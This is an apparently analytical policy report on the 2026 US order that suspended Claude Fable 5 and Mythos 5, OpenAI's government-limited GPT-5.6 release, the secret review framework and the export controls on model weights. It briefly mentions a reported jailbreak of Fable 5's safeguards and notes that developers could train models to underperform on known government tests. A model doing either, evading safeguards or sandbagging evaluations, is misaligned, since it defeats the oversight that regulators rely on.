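Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, dates Amazon's notice to 01:26 UTC on June 13, or 9:26 p.m. on June 12 in Washington, about four hours after the letter arrived. According to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions." Amazon told customers they could keep using other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

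The letter bound only Anthropic, so Amazon was acting on its supplier's request. Refusing would still have been legally risky, because the EAR also forbid a company to help with a transfer it knows is a violation.

Customers also lost access to Fable 5 on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft had announced Fable 5 in Foundry when the model launched. *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on June 29, while Fable 5 was still offline. Companies that signed up that day could use Anthropic's older models but not Fable 5, its best public model.

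The shutdown also affected resellers. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs an AI Gateway that gives developers one connection to many companies' models. Fable 5 was available there from June 9 to June 12 and was restored on July 1, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026).

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1 and was also back on Amazon Bedrock by then. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful test by a Japanese cloud consultancy that day. The Japanese version of the article gives the time as 3:50 p.m. in Tokyo, or 2:50 a.m. in Washington. The interruption on Bedrock therefore lasted at most about 18 days and five hours from Amazon's notice.

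The evidence for when Google and Microsoft cloud customers regained access is less precise. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic announced the models' return across its own platforms and cloud services on July 1, but this does not establish when each cloud's customers could first send a request.

The Bedrock test also raises the question of where the model was running. Classmethod found Fable 5 listed in Amazon's Northern Virginia and Stockholm regions on June 10, and in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo on July 1. If Amazon ran the model on servers in any of the foreign regions, the weights had left the United States, and the legal dispute over whether API access is an export would matter less for those copies. A listing does not prove this, because Bedrock can accept a request in one region and process it in another.

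When subscribers regained access to Fable 5, Anthropic let those on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly usage limits on the model until July 7. After that, it charged for the model through usage credits.

### What the letters meant for five users

The table assumes that the American and the Canadian work in the United States for the same software company, which never had Mythos 5 and is not on the June 26 list of trusted partners. The infrastructure operator is on the list. None of the foreign employees has a green card.

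| User | Letter of June 12 | Letter of June 26 | Letter of June 30 | What the user could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a US firm | No license needed | No change | No change | No Fable 5 until July 1 |
| Canadian employee of that firm | License needed for both models | License still needed | License no longer needed | No Fable 5 until July 1 |
| European company on a US cloud | License needed for both models | License still needed | License no longer needed | Fable 5 from about July 1; Mythos 5 only if Anthropic accepted it as a partner |
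| Foreign researcher at Anthropic | License needed for both models | License no longer needed for Mythos 5 | License no longer needed for Fable 5 | Neither model lawfully without a license until June 26, then Mythos 5, and Fable 5 from June 30 |
| US infrastructure operator | License needed only for foreign staff | Foreign staff no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 | Foreign staff no longer needed a license for Fable 5 | Mythos 5 again once Anthropic restored it after June 26; Fable 5 from July 1 |

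The American and her Canadian colleague at the next desk both lost access to Fable 5, although their legal positions differed. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the American could have kept using the model while the Canadian waited for a license.

The June 26 letter let foreign employees use Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards, while its other requirements "remain in effect until further notice," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Oddly, until June 30 a foreign researcher at Anthropic could lawfully study Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5.

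The infrastructure operator received permission to use the models before it regained access. After the June 26 letter, Anthropic told Axios that it was working to restore access for the approved organizations as quickly as possible.

### Documented and claimed losses

The outage is well documented, but most estimates of its harm are assertions by people with an interest in the outcome. Legion said in its complaint that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion may have delayed or abandoned work that only Fable 5 could do, but the case ended before a court examined the claim.

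On June 15, the Dutch innovation news site IO+ predicted in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the immediate economic damage in Europe would be limited, because no company there was likely to have built its business around such new models. Less dependent companies could still have had an interruption if their tools were set to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically.

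Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much work the restriction on its foreign staff stopped. In its June 12 and June 30 posts, the company did not say how many employees were affected or name any project that stopped. Foreign researchers may have lost two weeks of work on the models, or they may have moved to other tasks.

Security specialists made the strongest claims about lost defensive work. An open letter to the administration organized by Alex Stamos, and quoted by Steptoe, said it had "taken the best models away from defenders." Axios wrote that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies worldwide. Neither the quoted passage nor the Axios report identifies an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5. Better evidence would be the number of serious flaws that the model's users found and fixed each week before, during and after the outage. The loss was probably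 greatest for organizations with large amounts of old software and few specialists to review it.

It is also unclear whether the order drove customers to Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that they processed roughly 61% of the tokens in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. The article gives no comparable share for the weeks before June 12, so the figure cannot show whether the order had an effect. It also says that Chinese open-weight models had spread over the previous 18 months. Any later rise would be hard to attribute to the order, because the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI released new models in June and July.

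The 61% does not describe the whole market either. OpenRouter does not see the requests that customers send through Anthropic's own API or a company's own servers. And a share of tokens can differ greatly from a share of spending. If Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens on average and the others cost $10, a 61% share of tokens would bring in only about 14% of the money:

61 × 1 ÷ (61 × 1 + 39 × 10) ≈ 0.14

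### Macron's warning and the allies' position

On June 17, five days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, had lunch with technology executives at their summit in Évian, France. President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended. According to the National Law Review, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of harm to both American AI companies and the economies that build on their products if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight.

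Macron had a domestic interest in the argument because France is home to Mistral, the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier, according to the same article. But his point about American companies does not depend on that interest, since a foreign bank that expects to lose a model without notice has reason to pay less for it or to keep it out of systems that must run without interruption.

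The second letter did not resolve the allies' concern, because Lutnick's list of June 26 covered only institutions in the United States, whereas Anthropic's Glasswing program also had partners abroad. A Canadian utility could not use the model, even though a Canadian engineer at an American utility now could. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

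Lutnick withdrew the remaining license requirements on June 30, but not all foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. That week, Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) still described the model as limited to roughly 100 approved American organizations. In the second half of July, the National Law Review still described Mythos as available only to approved US institutions.

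In one respect, this left foreign applicants worse off than under the license requirement. Anthropic could then have applied to BIS on their behalf and received a formal answer. After June 30 there was no license to apply for, so a British bank or a Japanese ministry that wanted Mythos 5 had to persuade Anthropic, which was coordinating its decisions with officials without published criteria.

### Domestic models and backup suppliers

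The European Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act earlier in June, before the order. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that the act is meant to ensure that foreign states cannot decide whether the EU has access to strategically important AI. The article predicted that Brussels would see the shutdown as vindicating its policy.

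The same caution applies to spending on domestic models. The National Law Review lists funded programs in the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, but it does not attribute new money to the June order. It says these programs are unlikely to provide full independence. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI, and almost every national program relies on Nvidia's chips. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counts 59 notable models released by American organizations in 2025, 35 by Chinese ones and no more than eight by those of any other country.

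Many "sovereign" models also start from someone else's weights. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national program because Naver had used pre-trained components from elsewhere. Singapore already holds the weights it downloaded, so neither Washington nor Beijing can switch them off as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But the National Law Review argues that a model built on foreign weights inherits the legal exposure of the country its base came from, and that is true of future versions and some compliance duties.

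Companies had cheaper options. Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model, but a backup only helps if it stays available when the original is cut off. A firm that kept Opus 4.8 as its backup could still use it in June because the order named only Fable and Mythos. A model from another American developer would also have worked, but a similar letter could cover that model next time. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers would remain available after an order to any API provider, but the firm would have to buy or rent hardware and probably accept weaker results.

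Solicitors Journal suggests revisiting AI contract clauses, including those on export controls, compliance with law, suspension and force majeure, which excuses a party from its duties when an event beyond its control prevents performance. For example, an insurer in Munich might use claims software that runs on Fable 5. Without specific terms, the software maker might suspend the service on June 12, rely on force majeure and keep charging for the rest of the subscription. The insurer would want a right to stop paying, notice of any substitute model and a right to leave if the suspension lasts more than a set number of days. It would also want the software maker to test a substitute in advance, because terminating the contract would not restore claims processing.

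### Checking users' nationality

Anthropic changed its privacy policy in a way that could make a future shutdown narrower. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's article that Mondaq (2026) also carries, reports that the change was made while the restrictions were in force and lets the company collect data on citizenship and nationality. The firm presumes that Anthropic did this to comply with the order. The new policy does not mean that Anthropic checked every user's citizenship or nationality.

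Checking individual subscribers would be slow and intrusive but feasible, since banks already verify identity documents online. Checking the employees of business customers would be harder. Anthropic has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, in 56 countries. It would have to collect documents from all of them or trust their employer to sort them by citizenship. Steptoe warns that global firms might have to give lawyers and staff access to tools based on citizenship instead of role. An employer that did this in the United States would also have to comply with laws against citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing.

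Technical labels can distinguish users without identifying them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe one that Google introduced for its Gemini models on November 11. A reseller can add an anonymized code for each end user to its requests, so Google can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the reseller's whole project. A similar label could help Anthropic block one abusive customer of a coding assistant, but it would not show whether that customer is Canadian.

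Better nationality checks would mainly protect Americans. In June, Anthropic lacked nationality data, so American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their complaints added to the pressure on the government. If Anthropic could cut off only foreign persons, the next order would harm American customers less, and officials might find it easier to impose and keep in place. Foreign customers who submit their passports to keep using a model also give Anthropic the data it would need to exclude them.

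### Limits that companies set themselves

Many people outside the United States could not use Claude even before the June order, because Anthropic sells its products only in countries it chooses to support, which do not include China. In September 2025 the company extended this restriction to businesses anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries. These are contract terms, so a customer who breaks them can lose an account but does not commit an export offense merely by doing so.

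The different limits exclude different people.

| Limit | Who set it | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement of June 12 | US government | Foreign persons anywhere, and everyone outside the United States, unless licensed |
| Ban on use from unsupported countries | Anthropic | Anyone using Claude in China, whatever their nationality |
| Ban based on ownership | Anthropic | Companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate |
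| Selection of Mythos 5 partners after June 30 | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | Any organization that Anthropic has not accepted |

Before the June 12 order, a Chinese citizen working for a German manufacturer in Stuttgart could use Fable 5 under Anthropic's ordinary terms. The order covered him and all his German colleagues. A Stuttgart company owned by a Chinese group was not allowed to use the model before the order or after Lutnick withdrew the license requirement. Fable 5 therefore returned "globally" only to the countries and customers that Anthropic serves.

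Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which may deter some customers. It admitted in its June 12 statement that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. A European hospital whose own rules require immediate deletion might have to use another model, even though neither government forbids it to use Fable 5.

### Allied access by late November 2026

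By autumn, foreign customers could buy a newer public model than the one they had lost. Google Cloud made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available on November 9 and did not mention a limit to American customers in its announcement. Anthropic did not say in its public statements from the summer which foreign partners would get access to Mythos 5 or when.

Google offered another source of advanced defensive tools. On November 10 it released Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber, a version of its frontier model for defensive security work, and on November 23 it added Gemini 4 Neon for cyber. Customers need approval through Google's own allowlist, the Fairwind Program. Google offers the Neon version through endpoints in the EU as well as the United States, which suggests that it expects European users, but the release notes do not list the approved organizations.

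Those endpoints may help a European agency keep its data within the EU. They would give it little protection against another order like that of June 12, because an American company runs them and that order applied to every destination.

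## The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review process

On June 26, 2026, after the June 12 order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release but imposed no license requirement. OpenAI connected the arrangement to the voluntary review process that President Trump had ordered on June 2. It released the models to the public on July 9.

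### The executive order of June 2

Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is mainly about cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of its instructions are for federal agencies. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

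The part on new models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to complete two tasks. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models meet it. They also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers, under which a developer can:

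- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

These steps are all voluntary, and Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves new drugs, but that a draft in May already excluded this. A law firm's article on Mondaq notes that the third step still gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

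The May draft allowed officials up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final text allows up to 30 days, ending when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. Fortune (2026) describes this as access before "broader release," which could be misread as release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

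Two other provisions limit what a developer gains by taking part. Trump preserved agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls. He also stated that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could finish the review, release its model with the government's approval and still receive an export-control letter the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had only a consulting role in the voluntary process, but his department controlled the strongest means of pressing companies to join it.

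Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honor this order when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The framework was not due for almost eight more weeks, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow. It could have breached only an informal understanding with officials, and the two sides disagree about what that understanding was.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

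If 50 banks and utilities used powerful models to scan the same free software library, they might all find the same flaw and send 50 reports, some of them wrong, to the few volunteers who maintain it. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, check the results and send the volunteers one confirmed report with a proposed repair. But the clearinghouse would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service that broke in.

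Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse when Lutnick lifted the June 12 order. The clearinghouse is for flaws that models find in other software, whereas Amazon had reported a flaw in a model's own safeguards. Trump's order created no comparable place for officials to receive and check jailbreak reports.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, including at White House meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or the launch to include only about 20 customers.

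Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday, June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The next day, The Information reported that Altman had told employees about the limited release in a memo. OpenAI announced the release on Friday in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, which introduces three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

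In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Axios went further, reporting that each partner needed government approval, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, also calls the partners government-approved. OpenAI didn't name the partners, so it is impossible to check whether officials rejected anyone or accepted all of the company's choices.

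OpenAI said it agreed because it considered a short preview the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. It also had safety reasons for releasing the models in stages. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which placed it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. However, OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

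So the company would probably have staged the release to some extent anyway. The government seems to have been responsible for the approval of individual customers and for the small number of them.

The preview also covered Terra, which OpenAI described as performing about as well as its existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. Withholding Terra would do little to stop an attacker who could already buy access to GPT-5.5. There is some case for including Terra, since OpenAI reported that all three new models became much better at exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason. But the announcement gives no separate reason for restricting the smaller models.

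### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI complied but wrote in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default." It argued that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners around the world. Altman told employees in his memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI had made this clear to the government. He did not reject pre-release testing, which OpenAI had been doing with officials for weeks, but by late June officials were also deciding who could buy the product.

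OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales when officials restrict its customers, but the objection still has some force. Officials can judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing much about the market, but to choose 20 customers they have to compare thousands of organizations. They are likely to pick companies they already know and may overlook a small firm that maintains important software. Companies might also conclude that access depends on political favor, whether or not it does.

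Government agencies may know things that OpenAI does not, such as which utilities foreign hackers are targeting or which company is a front for an intelligence service. That would justify letting officials warn OpenAI about particular customers or suggest some that it had overlooked, but it is a weaker justification for making every other customer wait for approval.

### Whether a company could have refused

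OpenAI was legally free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes the June 2 order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial process, including the classified tests and a government-run review period. Ten days after the order, the administration showed that it could also keep a model off the market with a letter. A similar letter about GPT-5.6 would have left OpenAI with the same problem as Anthropic, unless it could reliably identify which users were foreign persons.

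A simple calculation shows how this changes a developer's choice. Let *q* be the probability that refusing leads to an order, and let *k* be how many times more a day of complete shutdown costs than a day of limited release. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days and the order against Anthropic 18. If a developer expected the same again, agreeing to the preview would be cheaper when:

*q* × 18 × *k* > 13

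If a day of limited release and a day of shutdown cost OpenAI the same, refusing is cheaper unless the chance of an order is above 72%. A day of shutdown probably costs much more, because customers have already built the model into their work and lose it without warning. If it costs five times as much, agreeing is cheaper once the chance of an order exceeds about 14%. OpenAI also could not have assumed that a shutdown would end after 18 days, since on June 26 the order against Anthropic was still partly in force and had no end date.

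Kessler came close to confirming this pressure in July, when he told the House that companies now knew about BIS's "tools". Lutnick would not have needed to mention the June 12 order for Altman to have it in mind.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why that work began. The order may explain why OpenAI accepted stricter terms than it had expected. But officials may also have asked for those terms because they had become more worried about cyber abilities after Amazon's report, and OpenAI may have found the request reasonable.

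Defenders of the process can also argue that companies get predictability in return. A developer that knows the tests, the length of the review and the likely conditions can plan its launch, whereas Anthropic lost a model three days after releasing it. OpenAI also wanted a repeatable process. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) wrote in late July that a finished framework could end weeks of uncertainty, although questions remained about how the review worked and whether it was truly voluntary.

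The benefit depends on whether officials treat a completed review as final. By Anthropic's account, the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and still ordered the model withdrawn. The June 2 order does not prevent that from happening again. Officials could reasonably want the power to withdraw a model if they discover dangers later, but they could promise to use it only on new evidence and after hearing from the developer. Without such a promise, a developer that submits its model gains goodwill and perhaps an early warning, but can't be sure the model will stay on sale.

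### The two cases compared

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Officials acted about a day after learning of the jailbreak; the order lasted 18 days | About a month of government previews, then 13 days of limited release |
| Published reasons | Lutnick did not publish his letter or the evidence | OpenAI explained the limit; the government's own assessment is not public |
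| Treatment of the company | A binding order on one developer, for models already on sale | A request to one developer, before release |
| Foreign access | License required for every foreign person and destination | Everyone except the chosen partners had to wait, whatever their nationality |
| Means of appeal | License applications and, in theory, a lawsuit | None |

The voluntary process was less disruptive than the order against Fable 5, mainly because it came before the release. The previews gave OpenAI time to prepare, and its customers did not lose a tool they were already using. But the public waited almost as long for GPT-5.6 after its announcement as Fable 5's users waited to get their model back.

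Whether the government treated the two companies equally depends partly on how similar their models were. An administration official had named Mythos as the threshold for a national security threat. OpenAI then reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. If officials had similar results, their request to OpenAI is consistent with the standard they had applied to Anthropic.

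Officials used a much milder measure against OpenAI than the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, and there was no publicly reported jailbreak of it. These differences could justify the milder treatment, but because the government didn't publish a standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials relied on them or simply found OpenAI easier to work with.

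Foreign customers were in some ways better off under the voluntary arrangement. OpenAI did not announce any restriction by nationality, so a Canadian engineer employed by one of the partners would not have needed a license. Software companies in Munich and Ohio alike could get access only if OpenAI and the government chose them. But officials who approve customers one at a time can favor American companies without a written rule, and there is no way to know whether they did without the partners' names.

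The clearest disadvantage of the voluntary process is that it offers no appeal. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June 12 order, even if its chances were poor, because there was a government decision to challenge. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have struggled to identify such a decision, because OpenAI could say it was following a request and the government could say OpenAI had chosen to comply.

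### A framework that the public cannot read

On July 2, a week before GPT-5.6's public release, the government was already negotiating voluntary release standards with several companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details.

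The administration completed the framework that month. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it one of the administration's most substantial efforts to set up a formal review of frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and no public version is known to have appeared in the following months.

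The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the scoring might show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. The government could still publish how long each stage takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can dispute it, because none of this would reveal the test questions.

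Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. She argues that secrecy favors the large companies that have read it, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Few small developers can currently train a model near the frontier, so most may never need the review. But a start-up that comes close would have to guess at rules its largest competitors helped write, and investors would find it harder to estimate how long a launch might take.

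### The first release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organizations in the company's Daybreak Access program received it first, and that paying ChatGPT subscribers and API developers would follow "in the coming days." OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities.

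By these accounts, OpenAI set the limits itself. It had already slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its safety overview that Astra was its first model to reach it. Because the federal framework is secret, outsiders can't rule out that officials influenced the terms.

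OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6 but planned a shorter wait between releasing it to the first customers and releasing it to the public. This was possible because the company had moved more of the testing before the launch and separated the most dangerous abilities from the product that everyone else received. OpenAI defined the groups by program membership and account type and announced no separate terms for foreign users. A foreign subscriber therefore had the same priority as an American one, at least in countries OpenAI serves.

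### The first release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach," according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. The article also reports that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process.

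Google's conditions for the program are stricter than an ordinary customer contract. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company runs background checks on applicants and forbids them to share or resell access. Members may give the cyber version of Gemini only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, and they must track which employees use it. At an American bank, a Canadian on the security team could therefore qualify even though American colleagues in sales could not. Restricting access by job is probably a better way to prevent misuse than restricting it by citizenship, and employers already know what jobs their employees do.

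Google chose these conditions, but the government seems to have affected the timing. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported at launch that Google would release the model more widely only after it had finished testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google had not given a date. If an agency had asked for more time, Google would have had to choose between waiting and releasing the model over the agency's objection.

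The wait lasted about two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* describes the model as available globally to developers and companies on Google's paid services. The first stage may also have included foreign users, since Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes the Fairwind members as governments and trusted partners, though it does not name the governments.

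### The White House accord of September 29

The day before Google announced Argon, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document that Trump presented as corporate "self-policing."

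Under the June framework, officials examine a model before its release, whereas in the accord the companies promised to check themselves. They agreed to monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems they should not reach. Each company also promised a review by its board, an external auditor and an internal team to make sure these controls work.

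Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

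An outside auditor could have helped in June, when officials had to choose between Amazon's warning and Anthropic's assurance that the jailbreak was minor. But each company hires its own auditor, so officials might still discount a favorable report. Auditors also mainly monitor the safety of a company's models over time, which is different from judging a new jailbreak within hours.

The accord does not determine who may use a model, because none of the promised controls covers the choice of trusted partners, the nationality of customers or the government's use of export-control letters. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June therefore has no more protection against another shutdown than it had before the companies signed.

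## Open-weight models and distillation

The US government could limit access to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because their developers still held the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and American export rules mostly stop applying. A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose part of its lead through distillation, in which a competitor trains another model on the first model's outputs. Open-weight releases and distillation both limit how long controls on a closed model can keep an ability from others.

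### Why published material falls outside the rules

The EAR's exclusion for published material applies when someone sells a book, speaks at an open conference or posts a file on a public website. A free download may not qualify if its license forbids users from sharing it. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes with the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and resell it.

The exclusion matters even for Chinese models, because copies are stored on American servers, including those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Without the exclusion, an American website could need a license to let someone in Brazil download a sufficiently powerful Chinese model.

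The exclusion exists partly because a license requirement cannot hide information that a foreign intelligence service can look up, and partly because American courts rarely let officials require permission before someone publishes. But the exclusion is part of BIS's own regulations, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software is still subject to the EAR, as are certain files for 3D-printing gun parts, even if posted online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights, but its 2025 rule exempted open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes that choice for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled.

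### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

Until 1996, the State Department licensed most strong encryption software as a munition. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, but exporters still needed a license for most strong products.

Companies could export weak encryption more easily, so some made two versions of their software. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many values, far too many to search. In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys, which put Americans at risk too.

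The rules also treated printed and electronic code differently. A publisher could export a book containing the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, but needed a license to post the same code online. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned such books and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, so it is not binding precedent.

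Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognized that code makes computers do things, so the government can regulate it more than it could an ordinary essay. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

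By then the government had abandoned most of the controls. From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption of any strength after a single review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the Commerce Department. American companies had been losing sales to foreign suppliers of strong encryption, which online commerce needed. The lawsuits added to the pressure, but no final judgment forced the change. In 2021, BIS dropped the notification requirement for most published code.

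### What carries over to weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and controls on either fail once someone has posted it online. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that both technologies set off the same political cycle, in which officials find a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and propose a ban too soon. It recommends regulating conduct instead.

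The speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers read code to learn one another's ideas and nobody reads weights that way. Researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and sharing them helps others check the results, so a court might still protect their publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. These might include a short deadline for officials to decide and quick access to a court.

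A frontier model is also much harder to reproduce than an encryption program. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, but training a frontier model from one also takes data, know-how and thousands of chips. Withholding weights therefore denies a foreigner more than withholding encryption software did. Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

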